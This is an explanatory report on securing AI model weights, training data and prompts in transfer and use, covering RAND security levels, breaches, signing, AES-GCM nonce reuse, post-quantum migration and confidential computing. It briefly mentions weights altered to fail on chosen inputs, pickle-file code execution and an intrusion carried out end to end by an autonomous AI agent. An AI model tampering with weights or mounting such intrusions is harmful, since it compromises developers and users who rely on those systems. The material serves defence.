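# Secure transfer of AI model weights, training data and inference outputs, and the rules on sending them across borders

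## What is transferred, who might take it, and what the law calls a transfer

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, in which a computer works through training data and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Inference means running the trained model on an input, called a prompt, to get an output. Weights, training data, prompts and outputs all move constantly between data centres, companies and countries.

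Security engineers try to ensure that only the intended recipient can read or change the transferred material, while lawmakers decide who may receive it. Data protection law protects the people the data describes, while national security data rules and export controls keep certain data and technology from certain states and persons. The engineering and the law are hard to separate because the legal effect of a transfer often depends on who can decrypt the material, and where.

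### Weights, training data and prompts

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the most capable models of the time, known as frontier models, in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Developers send the file from the training site to the data centres that serve the public. They also send copies to researchers who fine-tune the model (train it further for a narrower task), and sometimes to a customer who runs it on its own machines. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on defences against states,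 said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops in 2025.

A thief who gets a model's weights can use them at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast this with stolen know-how, which is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to act on it. Know-how is harder to guard, though, because someone can pass it on in a few sentences of conversation. Weights are tempting to steal because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words, though both figures are old. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training. A saboteur could instead alter the weights so that the model fails on chosen inputs and behaves normally on the rest.

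The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which included leaks, had earlier pointed to at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Training data vary far more in size. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, and a text collection of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A fine-tuning set can be much smaller. One hundred thousand hospital letters of five kilobytes each take up half a gigabyte, which fits on any phone. Laboratories copy much of their data from the public web and buy more from vendors, and businesses send their own records to whichever company fine-tunes a model for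 them. If public web text is stolen, its collector loses little more than an advantage, but the theft of hospital letters harms patients, who cannot replace their medical history as they would a password. Tampering does its damage later, after the model has trained on the bad examples and nobody can simply delete their effects from the weights.

A prompt containing a single question takes a few hundred bytes, and one of 100,000 words takes about 600 kilobytes, roughly one three-millionth the size of a two-terabyte model. Images and recordings add megabytes. A prompt usually goes from the user to an application company and then to whoever runs the model, and the output returns the same way. Users paste in contracts, symptoms and source code, so exposure is the obvious harm. Alteration matters more now that software agents act on outputs without a person reading them first.

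A developer can also train one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require transferring any weight files. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

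Two breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 show how closely these assets are kept together. The company runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Early that month, intruders used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", Claims Journal reported in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" may mean partly trained weights. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on October 24 an intruder came in through an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines. One customer was Notion, which makes workplace software. Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the attackers had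 accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, most of them impossible to attribute. Many of the users who typed those chats into Notion had probably never heard of Fireworks.

### Encryption and the three states of data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Engineers distinguish three states in which data need this protection.

- **At rest**, data sit on a disk or in a backup. Encryption here defeats a thief who walks off with the disk. It does nothing against an intruder who logs in with valid credentials, because the system decrypts the file for that account as it would for its owner.
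- **In transit**, data cross a network. Encryption defeats an eavesdropper on the line, and stops helping at the point where the receiving machine decrypts.
- **In use**, data sit in a processor's memory while a program works on them. Ordinary programs need them unscrambled there. Confidential computing narrows this gap by running the program in a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read.

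Secure transfer relies mostly on a few tools. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock data. It is fast enough for terabytes, and the standard cipher is AES, but getting the key to the other side safely is difficult. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. Because this method is slow, engineers use it to deliver or agree on a symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the data.

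A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, so a recipient who knows the correct hash can detect damage or tampering. But an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the published hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem. The sender uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this sender approved this exact file. The signature doesn't encrypt the file or show that it is safe.

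TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, combines all of these. The server presents a certificate, which is a public key that a trusted authority has signed, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on a new symmetric key and encrypt everything after that. For AI services, the important limit is that TLS encrypts a prompt only until it reaches the provider's server. It therefore protects a user from anyone snooping on a coffee-shop network, but not from the provider or anyone who has broken into the provider's systems.

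Attackers have mostly bypassed the mathematics of encryption rather than breaking it. RAND counted 21 high-severity software flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading implementation of TLS. The mathematics itself came into question on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said their findings did not extend to the post-quantum standards, a newer family of methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

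They named no algorithm. US government notices of December 2 also differed in tone. The National Security Agency, writing alone, described "a significant threat", while three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The remedy, a move to post-quantum standards, suggests that the flaws are in public-key encryption and signatures, because the standards replace those and leave symmetric ciphers alone. The best attack on AES in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) works only on a cut-down version of the cipher and affects no system in production.

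The practical worry in moving AI assets is that an eavesdropper can record a transfer today and decrypt it once the key exchange is broken. This is a greater risk for patient records, which stay sensitive for a lifetime, than for model weights, which may be obsolete within a couple of years.

### Attackers and security levels

Whether a defence is secure depends on who is attacking. RAND therefore sorted attacks on weights by the people, time and money behind them, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. The levels are cumulative.

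| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; managed keys; encryption in transit |
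| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | Interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

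RAND's security scale calls for encryption in transit from SL2, but protection in use only from SL4. Most of its other measures have little to do with encryption. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. The definitions become more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and engineers working towards it now plan for sealed enclosures and tight limits on outgoing bandwidth. The experts who contributed to the scale largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously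 hinder a determined great power.

Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3, with scattered SL4 measures. Anthropic, for instance, limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Both assessments are informed opinions, not audits. They are consistent with modest progress over the year, and both place the laboratories below the level needed to stop a capable state. The same essay recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Using a model is far short of holding its weights, but the group got in by an ordinary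 route.

Google DeepMind's safety framework assigns security levels from SL2 to SL4 as its models become more dangerous. A footnote quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the company aligns with the goals of the scale, not its concrete measures. The company recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

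The budgets in the table also date from 2024 and assume human attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company, which hosts models and datasets that other developers download, found no evidence of tampering with its public models. If agents can do the work of a hired team, one person may soon be able to mount an attack that once took a syndicate's budget, and SL3 would then have to stop many more attackers than it was designed for.

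### Personal data, borders and exports

Suppose a European hospital sends patient letters to a company in the United States, which fine-tunes a model on them and hosts it in Virginia. An engineer in Singapore then opens the model. Whether this is "a transfer" is three separate questions under different laws, and the answers can differ.

**Is it personal data?** Under European law, information is personal data if it relates to a person who is identified or can be identified. The letters plainly do, and as health records they get extra protection. Replacing names with codes does not change this for anyone who can reverse the codes. An output that reveals a patient's diagnosis is personal data too. Whether the weights contain personal data is disputed, and depends largely on how much of the letters someone can recover from them.

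**Has it crossed a border?** The letters crossed one when the hospital sent them to Virginia. The Singapore login may be another crossing, even though no file leaves the American server, because European law counts making data available to a recipient abroad as well as sending it. This depends on whether the engineer can open a prompt window, the weight file or the letters themselves, and on who employs her. European regulators expect the recipient to be a separate organisation, such as a Singaporean contractor or subsidiary. The American company's own employee, logging in from a hotel, generally does not qualify, though the company must still guard against the risks of her being there.

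**Is it a controlled export?** Under US export law, the answer depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use, not on the patients. If the engineer downloads the weights, the company has exported them to Singapore. Most exports need no licence, and whether this one does depends on how the rules classify the model. If she only types prompts, the weights stay in Virginia and the question is what the outputs disclose.

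Small changes to the case affect the privacy and export answers differently. If the engineer moved to an office in California, no new border would be crossed for data protection purposes. But if she were neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, showing controlled technology or source code to her would still count as an export. If the letters were jet-engine manuals instead, there would be almost no privacy question, but the export question would become serious.

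The effect of encryption also differs between laws. If the company stores an encrypted copy of the letters in Singapore and the key never leaves Europe, European law still counts this as a transfer, though keeping the key in Europe may make it lawful. US export rules, by contrast, do not treat sending unclassified technology or software as an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption and the sender meets certain other conditions, including limits on the countries where the data may be stored.

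## Packing, signing and encrypting model weights for a transfer

Suppose a developer wants to move a finished model with a trillion weights from the training site to another company's data centre. At eight bits per weight, the model takes up one terabyte. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry that in 80 seconds, but most of the work of a secure transfer happens before and after the data is sent.

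### Choosing a file format

PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's general tool for writing objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one of the instructions makes Python call a function that the file names. An attacker can use it to run any command on the computer that opens the file. The command runs while the file is loading, and the model may work normally afterwards, so the victim may not notice the attack. Newer versions of PyTorch refuse by default to call anything outside a short list of approved functions. This helps, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could get around this restriction in earlier versions and run code.

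Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, has no way to include instructions for the loading program to execute. The file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but the program is small and does little beyond checking that the blocks fit the file.

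This protection covers only the weights. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and a recipient who runs them is trusting the sender's code, just as with pickle.

### Listing and signing the files

A model of this size usually arrives as many files, called shards. The sender hashes each shard and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The manifest should also cover the configuration files, because changing those can change how the model behaves. The sender then signs the manifest. Signing each shard separately would be weaker, since an attacker could mix shards from two versions of the model and every signature would still be valid. A manifest also lets the recipient replace a damaged shard without downloading the whole terabyte again.

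The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a common format for this called Model Signing. It puts the manifest and the signature in one small file next to the model, without changing the model files. The signer can use a private key the company already holds, or use Sigstore, a free signing service, so developers don't have to keep a key secure for years.

With Sigstore, the developer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a work email. The software creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate tying the public key to that account for about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions, and discards the private key. Anyone who later receives the model checks that the signature matches the manifest, that the certificate names the expected account, and that the log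 entry dates from those ten minutes. An intruder who takes over the account can still sign as its owner, though the owner may notice the entry in the log. Because the log is public, a company moving an unreleased model may prefer a private log or its own key.

A valid signature proves where the files came from and that they haven't changed since signing, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. If an insider altered the weights before signing, or someone planted bad examples in the training data, the signature will still be valid. RAND recommends hashes, checksums and signatures for detecting unauthorised modification of weights. These work well, but only for changes made after signing. The signature on an old model also stays valid, so an attacker could pass off a withdrawn version as the current one. To prevent this, the sender should put a version number in the manifest, and the recipient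 should refuse any version older than the one it already has.

### Encrypting the files

The sender usually encrypts the shards with AES in a mode called GCM, which hides the data and adds a 16-byte tag that exposes any alteration. To protect the random AES key, the sender encrypts, or "wraps", it with a second key kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys on request but is built never to give them out. This is called envelope encryption. The recipient has its own module, and the sender wraps the AES key so that only that module can unwrap it.

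Using two keys is practical because a security module is far too slow to encrypt a terabyte of weights but can quickly encrypt a 32-byte data key. Replacing the wrapping key is also quick, since the company re-encrypts only the data key. But an intruder who takes over an account with permission to unwrap keys can get the data key without stealing the wrapping key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* therefore lists limits on who can access the weights alongside encryption at rest, in transit and in hardware.

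GCM also limits the length of a message. It splits each message into 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, which leaves room for 2³² − 2 blocks:

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes ≈ 68.7 gigabytes, or just under 64 GiB

One terabyte divided by 68.7 gigabytes (64 GiB) is about 14.6, so the sender needs at least 15 messages. In practice it would use more, because a recipient should not use any part of a message before checking its tag, and waiting for 64 GiB to arrive before finding an error is wasteful. With five-gigabyte shards, the model becomes 200 messages. Each message should include its position in the sequence, and the tag should cover that position. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two messages and both tags would still check out.

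Every message also needs its own nonce, a number that the sender uses only once with a given key. The nonce need not be secret, but repeating it is disastrous. From the key and the nonce, GCM produces a long stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines it with the data by the operation ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two messages P₁ and P₂ share a key and a nonce, they share S as well, and it cancels out:

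C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Suppose an engineer tests the transfer with a well-known open model, restarts the program, and sends the secret model with the same key and with nonces counting from zero again. An eavesdropper who recorded both transfers can download the open model, work out S, and read the secret model up to the length of the test files. Two tags made with the same nonce also give the attacker an equation that narrows the secret value behind all the tags to a few candidates. Knowing that value lets the attacker alter messages without detection.

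The simplest precaution is to use a new data key for every transfer and number the nonces in order from 0 to 14, or to 199, depending on the number of shards. An encrypted shard can safely be resent unchanged after a network failure, but a corrected shard in the same transfer needs a new nonce.

### Sending the files

The encrypted files can travel in several ways, and the extra protection differs.

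| Route | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | Encrypts the connection; the server proves its identity | A thief with a stolen password can connect as the client |
| Mutual TLS | Both machines prove their identity with certificates | A hacked machine still has a valid certificate |
| Paired network encryptors | Two dedicated devices at each end, from different suppliers, encrypt the whole link twice | Costly; no protection behind the devices |
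| Encrypted drives sent by courier | No connection to attack or record | Drives can go missing, and a thief can copy or swap them on the way |

TLS handles its own nonces, which removes one source of error. When it uses AES-GCM, its specification advises changing keys after about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes, so sending one terabyte over a single connection would call for two key changes. Mutual TLS is the sensible minimum between two companies that know in advance which machines should connect. With either ordinary or mutual TLS, the encryption often ends at a gateway in front of the destination server, and from there on only the envelope encryption protects the file.

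A network encryptor is a device on the link that encrypts everything passing through it, so an engineer cannot leave one program's traffic unencrypted by forgetting to switch encryption on. If two encryptors from different suppliers are placed in a row, a flaw or hidden back door in one still leaves the traffic encrypted by the other. The US National Security Agency (NSA) requires two independent layers of encryption for the same reason in its programme for sending classified information through commercial products.

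SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, points to paired encryptors for links between sites. It assumes a state attacker that can find or buy an unknown flaw in almost any single product, and its isolated network for weights rules out an ordinary internet connection. The first draft of an SL5 standard focuses on buildings, hardware and other things that a company must plan years ahead, to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Dedicated encryptors are hardware of that kind, whereas an engineer can switch on mutual TLS in an afternoon. Buying the two encryptors from different suppliers does not guarantee independent defences, because one mathematical advance could defeat both if they agree on keys with the same method.

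Couriers are still a practical way to transfer model weights. A one-terabyte drive that arrives in twelve hours delivers data at an average of 185 megabits per second, and a case of 100 such drives delivers 18.5 gigabits per second. The network is much quicker for a single model, but sending a drive by courier leaves no network traffic for an eavesdropper to record. The sender should deliver the key separately, and the recipient should first connect the drive to an isolated computer, since the drive itself could carry an attack.

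### Checking, releasing the key and deleting the copies

The sender can hold back the wrapped key until the files have arrived. If the manifest lists hashes for both the encrypted and the original version of each shard, the recipient can check that every shard has arrived intact before it can decrypt them. The sender then releases the key, ideally only after remote attestation has shown which software the recipient's machine is running. The recipient decrypts each shard, checks its tag, and compares its hash with the signed one before loading the model.

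A transfer leaves copies in upload folders, temporary storage, failed attempts and automatic backups, and these are hard to delete. Overwriting a file on a solid-state drive may not erase it, because the drive often writes the new data somewhere else. If every leftover copy is encrypted, the company can instead destroy the data key and its wrapped versions, which makes them all unreadable at once. This fails if someone saved a decrypted copy, and the sender usually cannot verify that the recipient has deleted anything. The company also needs to destroy old wrapping keys once no file depends on them, since each one could unlock past transfers that somebody kept.

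### Recorded transfers and post-quantum key exchange

Destroying a key does not help if an eavesdropper can later derive it from recorded traffic. Most TLS connections have used elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods, to establish their keys, and many older systems use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large enough quantum computer would break both. Nobody has built one, but the NSA warned in a December 2 advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

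In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he does not much mind who can read his Amazon purchases by then. Model weights go out of date quickly, so a quantum computer in the 2040s is little threat to a model sent in 2026. An attack that works on ordinary computers within a year or two would be a greater threat, because a model recorded in transit might still be worth stealing.

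ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards, is the replacement for older key exchange methods. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result. Most deployments use a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both to get the key. The common version, X25519MLKEM768, sends about 2.3 kilobytes more than the curve alone, which is negligible for a terabyte transfer. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as does OpenSSH, a standard tool for remote login and file copying, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

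If the wrapped data key travels through the same network, its wrapping needs upgrading as well as the connection. An eavesdropper who breaks an old wrapping method gets the data key and can then decrypt the whole model, however strong AES is. The sender can wrap the data key with ML-KEM too, or with an AES key that someone carried to both security modules in advance. The second option uses no public-key cryptography and would suit two sites that exchange models regularly, but it becomes unwieldy with hundreds of customers.

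Signatures are less urgent in one respect, since an attacker who learns to forge them in 2030 cannot go back and change a model that a recipient checked in 2026. But they are harder to replace. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that signatures are secure only once the recipient no longer accepts any vulnerable key. If a data centre accepts old signatures alongside the new post-quantum ones, called ML-DSA, an attacker will forge an old one.

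Governments and companies have brought forward their deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a 2026 US executive order moved federal agencies' deadline for finishing the transition from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set itself a target of 2029. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027.

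### Weaknesses found with AI

The new standards rely on younger mathematics than the old ones, and AI models have begun to test it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a later round of NIST's post-quantum standards and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack with one researcher, who was not a specialist in the field. HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in its lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether there was an efficient way to find it. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one got it to work, though the other gave it up as infeasible. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges.

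The number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). No weight transfer depended on HAWK, because it had not reached production systems. The episode is still a good argument for hybrids, because two years of expert review had missed the flaw.

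The attack on AES that Anthropic published alongside it covers only 7 of the 10 rounds in AES-128 and requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Anthropic also reported small gains against SHA-1, an older hash function, but announced nothing against SHA-256, the usual choice for manifests.

In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This result is more worrying for the new standards, though it has no practical effect on either. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had seen the work in advance, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The algorithm gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows,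 but both standards fix that dimension at 256. CIRG expects improvements but cannot yet tell whether they will ever extend to the real standards. It advises organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level that is practical for them, use hybrids and make each algorithm easy to replace. Delay would prolong reliance on methods that a far smaller quantum computer could break.

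None of these published findings weakens an algorithm that protects weights in practice. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in deployed cryptography that they said are unrelated to the November lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods, so outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are at risk.

Most suspicion has fallen on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. In its advisory, the NSA tells operators to look for curves other than two larger ones, but it still accepts RSA. Valsorda concluded from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already named the same larger curve and the same RSA keys, which makes the list weak evidence on its own.

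There have since been other signs that P-256 may be weak, but none is conclusive. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that, from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he did not know the details, and "broken" can mean only that it is weaker than designed. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, could not confirm that P-256 was broken and noted that Google may simply be following the NSA.

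This matters for model signing because Sigstore's tools have generally created P-256 keys by default. The ten-minute certificates would stop a forger who needs days to work out each key, but not one who can also forge the signatures of the log or the certificate authority. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. Bellovin likewise infers from the advisory that AI has made no progress on factoring, which would leave RSA safe for now. But Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Developers who can already sign with ML-DSA do not need to decide which of them is right.

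## Protecting weights and prompts while a computer is using them

A computer that receives an encrypted model has to decrypt it before running it, and it has to decrypt every prompt too. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation avoid this step, but they are far too slow for the largest models.

On a rented server, the weights, prompts and answers are unencrypted in memory while in use. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that several parties could read them there, including anyone with physical access and whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. RAND's list of controls for deployed weights includes none for this stage. Confidential computing tries to fill this gap by having the processor block the host's access to this data.

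### How confidential computing works

Suppose the developer has sent its one-terabyte encrypted model to a data centre abroad and kept the key. The host starts a confidential virtual machine using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything this virtual machine writes to main memory, with a key that never leaves the processor. It also stops the hypervisor from secretly swapping or moving the virtual machine's memory, though the host can still switch the machine off.

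As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial software. The result is called a measurement.

The virtual machine then creates a pair of keys and asks the processor for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the new public key and a random number the developer has just sent. The processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. On AMD chips, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the signing key is derived from both the firmware versions and a secret built into the chip, so a chip running old firmware cannot pass as an updated one.

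The developer, or a verification service acting for it, now checks the report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the firmware must have no known security flaws, and the measurement must match software the developer has approved. The random number must also be correct, which prevents the host from replaying an old report.

Most of the computing happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which need a separate check. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted channel using the same AES-GCM method that protected the model in transit.

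The developer should release the data key only after that. The developer's security module wraps the key with the public key from the attestation report, so only that virtual machine can unwrap it. The virtual machine then decrypts the model and loads it onto the GPU through the encrypted channel.

NVIDIA leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted. It blocks outside access to that memory and relies on it being hard to tap, because it is inside the same package as the chip. The fast links between GPUs are also unencrypted on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the newer Blackwell generation can encrypt them.

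### Whom the owner still has to trust

The owner must trust the makers of both the processor and the GPU. A design flaw or a leaked signing key could let an attacker produce a convincing report for an unprotected machine. The owner must also trust whoever checks the report. If the host runs the verification service, the check gives the owner little protection against the host.

The author of the measured code matters just as much. A program that copies every prompt to an outside server would still get a valid report. Users can guard against this only if they, or someone they trust, can read the code and confirm that it produces the published measurement.

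Large models run on several GPUs at once, so protecting them also depends on the connections between GPUs. On servers with NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, the host's software configures the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a customer can verify the processor and each GPU, but not the software that configures the switches or the routes it sets.

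### Keeping weights from the host

A developer that runs its model on someone else's machine writes the measured code itself, so it mainly has to guard against the host. The host supplies the building, electricity and hardware, and should hold only an encrypted copy of the model.

This arrangement can also suit a customer with sensitive data. A hospital could run the developer's model in its own server room, so that patient letters never leave the building and the hospital cannot copy the weights. But the hospital would also need to inspect the developer's code or block its outside connections, because software with a valid report could still send the letters to the developer.

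### Keeping prompts from the operator

A user who wants to hide prompts from the company running the model is in a weaker position, because that company usually also writes the code. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service intended to keep even their own staff from reading prompts. The services differ in how much of this outsiders can verify.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the service to Google Cloud in June 2026, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for features on Pixel phones. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s to summarise messages and suggest replies.

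An Apple device checks the server's measurement against a public log, according to Converge Digest. WhatsApp does the same with a log kept by Cloudflare, so Meta cannot change the software without leaving a public trace. Google's arrangement requires more trust. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), an internal Google service checks each server and gives a secret key to those that pass, and phones connect only to servers with such a key. At that time, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

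The companies also differ in what they publish. Apple has promised to release all the software that runs on the service, along with research tools, and to let security researchers test live machines through its bug bounty programme. Google publishes hashes of its software, which lets outsiders detect changes to a program but not see what it does. The security firm Trail of Bits found in August 2025 that reviewers could not rebuild the software for WhatsApp's virtual machine and get the same measurement, which made it harder to confirm that the service was running the published code.

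That finding was one of 28 in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), eight of them serious. The servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. WhatsApp also accepted attestation from AMD machines that did not belong to Meta, which could have let someone with a compromised machine elsewhere pose as Meta's server. These mistakes were in how Meta used the technology, not in the chips, and ordinary users could not have noticed them. According to CyberInsider, Meta fixed most of the problems before launch. The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper includes the GPU check described above.

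Google commissioned a 100-person-day review from the security company NCC Group. NCC Group (2025) did not examine the AMD-based platform on which part of the service depends. It found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and this leak could identify users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

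Of the three, Apple offers outsiders the most to verify. On Google Cloud, it also keeps an add-only ledger of every machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate a server. But Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer of 2026. InfoQ (2026) also noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they were using, so a user can know which software handles a prompt but not which country processes it.

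### The cost in speed

The GPU itself runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. The delays come from the encrypted channel between the CPU and the GPU, where transfers that would normally overlap run one at a time.

On a B200, another Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU. A common serving program, running a model with nine billion weights, sends about 185 instructions every time it produces the next token for each user:

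185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With eight requests in a batch, each step took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode, close to the predicted difference. The model therefore produced a third less text in the same time. In a larger batch each step takes longer, but the extra delay stays about the same, so the percentage loss shrinks.

Using several GPUs adds a second overhead because they have to encrypt the data they exchange. This overhead depends on the share of their time the GPUs spend communicating, and a larger batch does not necessarily reduce it.

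The table shows the loss in output. The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), the B200 results from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 results from Yin and Wang.

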